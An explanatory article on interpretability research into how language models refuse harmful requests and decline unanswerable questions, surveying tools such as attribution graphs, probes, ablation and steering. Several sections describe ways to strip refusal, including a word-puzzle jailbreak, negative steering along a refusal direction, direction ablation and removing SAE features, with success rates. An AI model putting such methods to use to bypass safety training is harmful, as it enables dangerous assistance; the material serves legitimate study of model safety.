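# Interpretability evidence of competing internal pathways in refusal and deception

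## What computation lies behind a single word of a model's answer?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Companies that build chat assistants train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and to answer most others. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain such behaviour from the computation inside the network. Researchers can now partly trace which internal computations pushed a model towards refusing, complying or stating something false. Sometimes they find computations that pushed towards incompatible answers at the same moment.

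*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt hid a request for weapon instructions inside a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle and began to comply, then started its next sentence with "However" and declined. Partway through the compliant sentence, it still gave a probability of about 5% to the word "I", which usually begins its refusals. Lindsey and colleagues describe "two competing tendencies" at that point, one to refuse and one to finish the explanation.

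To determine whether two processes inside a model were in conflict, we have to start with what the network computes when it produces one word. Whether we can infer anything about motives from competition between computations is a further, harder question.

### From text to probabilities

One run of the network, from the text so far to probabilities for the next token, is a forward pass. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,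 write the stream after L layers as a sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and every other term is what one attention or MLP block added.

An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel. To update a position, a head computes a query for that position, and a key and a value for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. Some of the tools below deal only with how a head copies information through the values, and not with how queries and keys set the weights.

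After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and every head and MLP block contributes a positive or negative amount to it. The network also rescales the stream before scoring, so the sum is exact only if one holds that scale fixed for the given prompt. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

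### How contributions compete

A pathway is a chain of features or components that carries influence from the input to an output token. Suppose a refusal pathway adds 3 to the logit of "I", a grammar pathway adds 5 to the logit of "To", and no other token matters. The probability of "I" is then e³ / (e³ + e⁵), or about 12%. If the refusal pathway adds 5 instead of 3, the two logits are equal and the probability of "I" rises to 50%.

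The two words are realistic choices. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) track refusal by the probability of a token that begins one, such as "I". Claude 3.5 Haiku's compliant sentence in the case above began with "To".

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Subtracting two units from the logit for "To" raises "I" to 50%, and so does adding two units to the logit for "I". A higher probability of refusal therefore does not show whether the refusal pathway grew stronger or its rival grew weaker. The two pathways in the example also need not affect each other, since they compete because probabilities must add up to one. Inhibition is a stronger relation, in which activity in one feature lowers the activity or effect of another before the model computes the final logits. Evidence of competition is often easy to get, but it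 does not establish inhibition.

One pathway can compete with another mainly by suppressing its answer, as an example unrelated to safety shows. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt favours "Google", and stored knowledge favours "Apple". A few attention heads had most of the influence on which answer the model gave. The heads that helped the true answer did so mostly by attending to the false one and lowering its logit, with little effect on the true answer's logit. Removing two of these heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

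Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and in the larger Pythia 6.9B. In the more modern Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly promoted the copied word, while several supported the true word. The copied word's logit was also markedly lower when the prompt did not repeat the false sentence word for word. The mechanisms do compete, but the components involved vary across models and prompts.

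### Tools that read the computation

The **logit lens** applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Middle layers may represent information differently from the final layer, so researchers often prefer the tuned lens, which first applies a correction fitted to each layer. Epifantsev and colleagues used it to follow Llama-3.1-8B through questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On open questions that the model tended to refuse, the probability of "I" climbed gradually from about layer 11. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while that of "I" stayed near zero. These results are correlational, since they show what information can be read from each layer but not whether later layers use it. The newer Jacobian lens uses derivatives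 to estimate how an activation tends to influence the model's output at the current and later positions.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the falsehood of a statement, from a model's activations. High accuracy proves that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. Researchers can check for one problem by training a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy reflects the classifier's capacity more than anything in the model.

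Single neurons are poor units of analysis because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) instead represents an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then give each feature a label, such as "harmful request", based on the texts that activate it most. The label is based only on correlation until someone changes the feature and observes what happens to the output.

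*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a **cross-layer transcoder**, which goes further than describing an activation by learning to imitate the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model whose parts people can label. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights at their original values and add correction terms for the remaining differences. The replacement then matches the original's output exactly, though it may still reach that output through different mechanisms.

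Researchers use this adjusted replacement to draw an **attribution graph**, a diagram of how features raised or lowered one another and the output on a single prompt. The strength of an arrow is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming arrows. If a "harmful request" feature sends +4 to a refusal feature and another feature sends −3, the refusal feature receives 1, and the negative arrow is a possible case of inhibition. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why an attention head attended to particular positions.

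The arrows represent causal effects within the replacement model, but they are hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested their hypotheses by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

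### Tools that change the computation

**Ablation** removes a component or a direction to see what changes. Epifantsev and colleagues ranked the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much they added to the logits of the four answer letters. They then ablated the top ten on questions that the model answered correctly in multiple-choice form but mostly refused in open form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64–0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers barely changed either probability. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, the study's other model.

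Taken at face value, those averages mean that the gap between the two logits narrowed by roughly two units, as in the invented example above. The heads clearly have a causal effect on refusal, but the mechanism is less clear. The probability of "I" may rise because the letters no longer compete as strongly with it, or because the heads had been suppressing refusal features, and the two probabilities fit either explanation. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since another part of the network may do the same job.

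In **activation patching**, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a harmful and a harmless request. They replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, then measure how much the difference between two logits changes. If copying one head's output from the harmful run raises the logit for "I" above the logit for "To" on the harmless prompt, that output was enough to reverse their order in that setting. Path patching does the same for a single connection between components. Both methods give causal evidence, but only for the inputs, locations and pair of tokens the researchers chose.

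**Activation steering** adds a vector to a model's activations, or subtracts it, without retraining. The usual recipe for the vector is a difference in means. For refusal, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed

s = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

from 128 training prompts of each kind, with h the activation at one chosen layer and token position. They then applied the rule

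h ← h + αs

at every token position. A positive α induces refusal of harmless requests, and a negative α makes the model comply with harmful ones. A direction with these effects is a refusal direction.

Successful steering is evidence of causation, but it does not explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector can affect several features at once, or work through pathways that play little part when the model refuses without steering. Cheng and colleagues therefore studied how the vector works in three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. About a tenth of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Freezing every head's attention weights reduced steering performance by only 8.83%, so the vector acts mainly by changing what information heads copy, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they attend to.

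### Competition in one pass and change over many

A model writes each token in a separate forward pass, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A response that complies and then refuses can therefore arise in two ways, which people often confuse. Competing pathways may push towards incompatible tokens within the same forward pass, or the model may change course over several passes, as the text it writes alters which pathways are active or how strong they are.

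At the start of its half-compliant answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku put the puzzle's solution together letter by letter without forming an internal representation of the whole word, according to the attribution graph. Nothing had yet triggered refusal, so it was not competing with compliance. Some tokens later, features for the dangerous request were active, and the two were competing within a single pass. The model gave a 5% probability to "I", which would have begun a refusal. About one sample in twenty would therefore have turned to refusal at that point after the same internal computation, so two transcripts can end in opposite ways by chance alone.

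A model can start to comply with a request and then refuse many tokens later. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), two AI models acting as annotators identified 31 responses that did this, with the refusal starting a median of 22 tokens in. The model therefore typically runs about twenty forward passes between the opening and the refusal, each on a longer input than the last.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied several reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They measured how strongly the models' activations pointed along refusal vectors while the models read and answered harmful requests. The signal dropped sharply at the first generated token. The vast majority of responses opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The first token affects the rest of the response even when the model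 didn't choose it. Forcing a single safety-related token such as "Safety" into that position cut the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 37% to 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 49% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter one.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tracks how the outcome develops by cutting a chain of thought after each sentence, letting the model finish the response ten times from each cut, and scoring the results for compliance. On the test prompts, different chains of thought led the same model to different outcomes, so these prompts are clear cases of a result that takes shape over many passes.

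The tools differ in which of these processes they can study. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over a long response remains difficult for them. Resampling can be used to study a long response, but it does not show what happens inside a single pass. To show that two pathways competed, researchers need evidence that both were active at the same position in the same pass and that changing one shifted the odds between the tokens they promote, which a transcript that reverses course halfway does not provide.

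## Is refusal one mechanism or many?

Before we can claim that a refusal pathway competed with another pathway, we need to know what counts as the refusal pathway. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found that removing one direction from a model's activations suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, and adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work has repeated both effects, but it has also given good reasons to doubt that a single mechanism produces them.

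### The single direction and its revisions

Researchers compute the refusal direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones, so the direction includes whatever differs on average between the two groups. If a model had five separate refusal mechanisms, all more active on harmful prompts, the direction would point partly along each, and removing it would weaken them all. The fact that removing the direction suppresses refusal is therefore compatible with one mechanism or several.

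In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese*, they found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles need not be independent, because changing one can alter the effect of the other.

How much any one direction matters to refusal varies even between closely related models. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) removed a refusal direction from three small Ouro models. In Ouro-1.4B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13%. The rate fell only from 98% to 75% in a version of the same model with extra reasoning training, and from 95% to 89% in a larger reasoning version.

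In reasoning models, the written chain of thought may carry part of the refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering was only partly effective when the chain of thought was fixed, and worked better when the model could rewrite its reasoning under the steering vector. A compliant chain of thought written under steering also influenced the answer after the researchers switched the steering off.

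### From a specific danger to a refusal

A direction describes a difference between activations, but not how the model produced that difference. Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the word-puzzle case. They asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model would advertise either chemical alone but refused to advertise the two together, so it had to infer the danger from the combination.

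In the attribution graph, features for the key words activated features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. These fed into general "harmful request" features, which fed into features for an assistant refusing. The refusal features raised the logit of "I". The boundaries between the last groups were fuzzy.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed different parts of this chain:

- When they suppressed the features for the chemical danger, the model wrote the advertisement. It did eventually add a warning, because the intervention did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own answer.
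- When they suppressed the "harmful request" features, the model did not refuse at once. It still had the knowledge of the danger, and it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement.
- When they suppressed the features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant, the model opened with a warning in capital letters.

In the graph, negative arrows ran from the assistant and refusal features to a group of features for warning the user, which may explain the last result. Refusal apparently inhibited another cautious response, so competition inside a model need not be between safety and compliance. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers pushed the features to minus two or three times their usual activity, a much larger change than removing them.

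To see whether the chain was typical, they drew graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that assistants should refuse. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused and were strongly connected to one another. They clustered weakly by meaning into several groups, a more complicated structure than a single yes-or-no switch. Features for particular subjects, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals, were upstream of a general "harmful request" feature. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes separate work in which Lee and colleagues traced SAE features that causally activate the refusal direction.

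The features for particular harms mostly responded to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. When Lindsey and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on such text, they found very few refusal features. They therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that post-training connects these to general "harmful request" features and then to refusal.

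Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the assistant built from it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal directions before and after post-training in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.155. That is about twice the value from a matched chance comparison, so the base model had only a weak precursor of the later direction.

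Both results fit the account from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but some evidence points against it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused a substantial share of requests, and refusal directions taken from the finished assistants also worked in the base models. The findings may be compatible, because a direction taken from an assistant can push a base model towards refusing even if the base model makes little use of that direction on its own.

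### Do different refusals share a mechanism?

Assistants refuse for many reasons besides harm. A request may be too vague to answer, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model has a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 refusal categories in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

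They then steered along each direction in turn on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse and half of which it should answer. They had chosen the prompts so that each model refused half of each group before steering. In most cases the results were nearly the same whichever direction they used. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate rose to 92–100% on the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% on the benign ones, but rates this close to the maximum would look similar even if the directions worked differently. The weaker results for the incomplete-requests direction are more informative. This direction raised refusals in Llama-3-8B only to 65% on the first group and 70% on the second, and it left Qwen-7B almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%. Where it had an effect, it made the model refuse more of both groups without helping it tell them apart.

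The wording of the refusals did change. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals that stressed its non-human nature, while the direction for incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion. A possible explanation comes from an SAE analysis, which found a small core of features that recurred across categories at the last position before the answer, along with a long tail of features specific to one style or subject.

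The removal experiments are harder to interpret because two of the results appear to conflict. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of the non-safety refusals remained. Yet on a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused, removing it undid only 2% of refusals in Gemma-2-9B, 14% in Llama-3-8B and 13% in Qwen-7B. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81%, 70% and 87%. The mixture probably averages out what is peculiar to each category and leaves what they share. If so, Arditi and colleagues were right that one direction can control most refusals, but that direction summarises several kinds of refusal.

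Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for a cleaner separation in Gemma-2-9B between refusals of dangerous requests and refusals to disclose things about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.252. Ablating 250 SAE features associated with dangerous content cut refusals of dangerous requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to disclose at 100%. Ablating 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusals to disclose from 100% to 35% and left refusals of dangerous requests at 95%.

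The separation is less complete than these percentages suggest. An AI judge found that the ablation had mostly turned formal refusals to answer questions about the model into evasions. The model disclosed little more than before, and the change in its compliance was not statistically significant. Khindkar and Povarova also added the dangerous-content direction while the model was declining to discuss itself. It still declined, but words about harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size.

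They favour two distinct circuits over two detectors feeding one shared refusal mechanism, mainly because the effects appear at different depths. However, ablating the dangerous-content features late in the network also weakened refusals about the model itself, which suggests some shared machinery there. The question remains open because most tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, measured the overlap between refusal circuits for five categories of request: crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each category, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts followed by a refusing opening, then on the same prompts followed by a complying one. They estimated how much each MLP output channel contributed to the difference and counted the top 20% as the circuit. Between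 pairs of circuits, the Jaccard index (the number of channels in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.571 and ranged from 0.540 to 0.609.

For circuits of equal size, this means any two share about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% by chance. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since every category used the same set of refusing and complying openings. The circuits also leave out attention heads, and channels outside them can support refusal too. Training the most important channels to refuse raised the refusal rate on crime prompts from 42% to 84%, but training the least important ones still raised it to 65%.

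### Features that become active when others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2025) found that refusal violates an assumption behind ablation, that the rest of the network carries on as before. They searched for sets of SAE features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance, and succeeded on 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. The sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features never worked in Llama and worked on five prompts in Gemma.

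Of the features that seemed necessary, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were not active at all on the prompts in question. Yet when the researchers removed only the active features, successes dropped from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that removing the active features allows inactive ones to switch on and sustain the refusal. In Llama, 74% of these initially inactive features did become active after the removal, nearly always on the marker that opens the text.

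It is less clear that the reserve features are specifically about refusal. Many are labeled as relating to punctuation or programming, and heavy ablation may disturb the network and activate unrelated features. Artificially raising the reserve features' activations gave mixed results. Gemma began to describe meditation as harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it, while Llama produced garbled sentences containing "no".

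### Recognising harm without refusing

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the danger when it wrote a safety announcement about bleach and ammonia, but it did not refuse. *Minionese* credits Zhao and colleagues (2025) with showing that representing harm and refusing are separate in general. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction a few tokens later, and showed that the two had different causal effects. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) removed the refusal but left the harmfulness signal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some previously published "refusal directions" may represent harm in general rather than an assistant's refusal.

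Weng and colleagues measured where in the network each of the two arises. They scored a residual stream h by comparing the logits z of words that open refusals with those of words that open compliant answers:

score(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusing words) − log Σ exp(z of complying words)

The amount of refusal that an attention or MLP block writes is the change in this score across the block. The researchers averaged this amount over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Information about harm was easiest to read from attention outputs, especially in early layers, but MLP blocks wrote most of the refusal. Post-training increased the amount the MLPs wrote in all 18 pairs, and the median share of positive MLP writing from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. When the researchers changed the attention outputs but reset the later MLP outputs to their original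 values, much of the effect on refusal disappeared. The method favours late layers because it applies the final scoring step to every layer, but the result of this last experiment does not depend only on that bias.

Their figures also show that components within one network have opposing effects on refusal, so these models evidently refuse without every component promoting it. Some blocks widen the difference in refusal score between harmful and harmless prompts, and others narrow it. Among MLP blocks, the narrowing was 78% as large as the widening before post-training and 32% afterwards. Among attention blocks, the narrowing still exceeded the widening after post-training, by a factor of 1.2.

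Other models show the same split between harm and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Reblitz-Richardson studied what information refusal depends on. In OLMo-3, swapping activations between matched requests showed that refusal responded to a narrow harm signal and to little of the broader moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong. Ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but lowered the moral judgement score only from 75% to 73%. The swapping result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and in a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal did depend on broad moral content.

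Azizi and colleagues tested how much computation a model needs to get from recognizing a harmful prompt to refusing it. They used recurrent-depth models such as Ouro, which run the same block of layers several times, with the number of loops set by the user. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well after one loop (AUC 0.967, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) as after all four (0.986). But the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 13 percentage points after one loop and 83 after four. With two loops instead of four, the model kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics, but the share of harmful prompts on which it gave real help rose from 4% to 21%.

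After one loop in one Ouro model, the refusal direction still differed from the final one (cosine similarity 0.486). Adding the final direction at that stage raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless prompts from 49% to 69%. In two other Ouro models, adding it raised both rates by similar amounts, which restored refusal but not the ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

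Refusal is not inherently slow. In Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model whose 28 layers each run once, removing two layers reduced mathematical ability by more than a third but the gap in refusal rates by only about a tenth. Training also affects how early refusal appears. When Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B to refuse at randomly chosen depths, the gap after one loop was 40 points, compared with 12 after standard safety training. Refusal seems to need as much computation as the model had available when it learned to refuse.

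### What "the refusal pathway" can mean

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether refusal is a funnel, in which many detectors of particular harms feed a few general features that trigger one or more standard refusals. The evidence fits a funnel with a fairly wide neck. The inputs differ by subject, different refusals share much of the later machinery, and the choice of words is partly separate. There are probably backup mechanisms as well. "The refusal pathway" is therefore a reasonable name for whatever carried influence from the request to the refusing token on a particular prompt, but we cannot expect to find the same pathway unchanged on the next prompt, still less in another model.

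Active "harmful request" features show that a refusal pathway could have competed with another pathway, but they don't establish that it did, because a model can recognise harm and still produce almost no refusal signal.

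## How does a model decide between answering and saying it does not know?

Assistants also decline questions when they lack the answer. These refusals provide the clearest traced case of inhibition between pathways.

Pretraining does little to teach a model to admit ignorance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual markers of a conversation. The model did not know the name but continued with "Pickleball". The guess was reasonable, since such a sentence nearly always continues with a sport, but it was also a hallucination, a fluent statement with nothing to support it. When they asked as a user which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers wanted to know why it had not guessed this time.

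### A default that familiar names switch off

Two pathways were active in the attribution graph for the first token of the apology. In one, features for sports activated features that promote the name of a sport. The other ran through "can't answer" features, which activate when an assistant says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. The model apologized, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the sports pathway as "outvoted".

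The "can't answer" features received direct input from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant. The model therefore seems to decline by default, and something has to switch that default off before it can answer. "Unknown name" features also helped activate the "can't answer" features. They took input from the name itself and from a general feature for first names, so they too are probably on by default whenever a name appears.

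The "can't answer" features are on by default, and nothing switched them off for Batkin. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features were weaker or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball". Features for Michael Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which had inhibitory connections to the "can't answer" features.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dialogue features add 6 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unknown name adds 2, and the feature is active only when its total input is above zero. For Batkin, the total is 8, so the feature is active. For Jordan, the 2 is absent and the "known answer" features subtract 7, so the total is −1 and the feature is inactive. If the "known answer" features are only weakly active and subtract 4, the total is 2, so the feature is active but may be too weak to prevent an answer.

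When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question should have produced a refusal, but it did not. Perhaps the "known answer" features were still suppressing the default refusal, or perhaps the connection matters less than the graph suggests. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity on these prompts, so the mechanism is probably only part of what decides the answer, as Lindsey and colleagues also conclude. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they present their cases only as proofs that a mechanism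 exists.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said that it could not confidently name one.

On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers switched them on, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and the model hallucinated. Stronger interventions had a larger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Substantially suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active, and eventually the model refused.

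This pair is better evidence of inhibition than a changed answer alone, because the researchers also observed the "can't answer" features rise and fall. However, some of that agreement with the graph can follow automatically from how they apply an intervention, so they give the most weight to changes in what the model writes. Here the features and the model's output both moved in the predicted direction.

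The misfire can be explained without a goal of deceiving the user. Recognising a name usually goes with knowing something about the person, and recognition inhibits the model's default of saying it does not know. The model recognised Karpathy's name but lacked the fact it needed, and once it was going to answer, a celebrated paper from his field was a plausible guess. One pathway inhibited a competing one, and the result was a false statement. Inferring conflicting motives from inhibition therefore requires ruling out this kind of explanation first.

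### Earlier evidence from entity recognition

A few months before the Claude work, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found features for known and unknown names in Google's small open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature they computed

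separation score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

and the reverse for features that detect unknown names. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that it had to work for films as well as for athletes. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan".

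In tests of the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing its direction from the model's weights cut them sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As with Claude, the steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

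The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to say it does not know, yet their features still controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training apparently connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour, much as it seems to connect existing knowledge of harm to refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues also found inhibition in the opposite direction, from unfamiliarity to recall. When Gemma recalls a fact, certain attention heads in the later layers attend to the name and copy information about it to the final position. These heads attended less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. So in Gemma, a signal of unfamiliarity both promotes a refusal and weakens the recall that would compete with it. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku could not show this second effect because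 they hold attention fixed.

### Do other models have the same default?

Researchers have not yet found the whole circuit in an open model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reviewed attempts to reproduce attribution-graph findings in small open models. Their list of reproduced findings includes two-step reasoning about Dallas but not the "known answer" circuit. They also list finding important suppressive connections in these graphs as an open problem, because a graph shows why the model did one thing but not why it failed to do another.

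An informal test on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used the Batkin sentence on a base model, which had no default refusal to suppress. The model's first guess was golf. Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. Setting the same features to five times their natural activity lowered the probability of "basketball" to 1.6%. This is weak evidence about a general signal of familiarity, because the boosted features presumably included Jordan's connection with basketball. A better test used the 106 features that were active for three famous people and for none of the unknown names. Removing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.8%, less than removing 535 random features did.

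A model can also detect unfamiliar names yet almost never refuse or hedge when asked about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about famous, obscure and invented names. Probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model (AUC 0.99 to 1.00). Yet the models' 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, included only two refusals and one hedge.

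How readily a model declines to answer varies separately from what it knows. On the benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a sound description of 38.8% of the subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of questions and Gemma under 3%.

The broadest study of this balance is by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer, or for which the supplied text lacks the needed information. Before the model wrote anything, they computed

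margin = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

A positive margin predicts an answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the leading answering token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining one. Across the models, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more.

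Since logits are sums, Nguyen and colleagues could divide the margin between answering and abstaining among attention heads and MLP blocks. They then trained adjustable gates on these components to find the ones that mattered, which made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to outweigh them. Even when the model abstained, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network.

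That looks like the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default unless knowledge overrides that. The two accounts may still be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues measured direct contributions to the final logits, and a "can't answer" feature could be active early and affect those logits only through later layers. Their questions also differ from those used with Haiku, since many are about things nobody knows rather than unfamiliar names.

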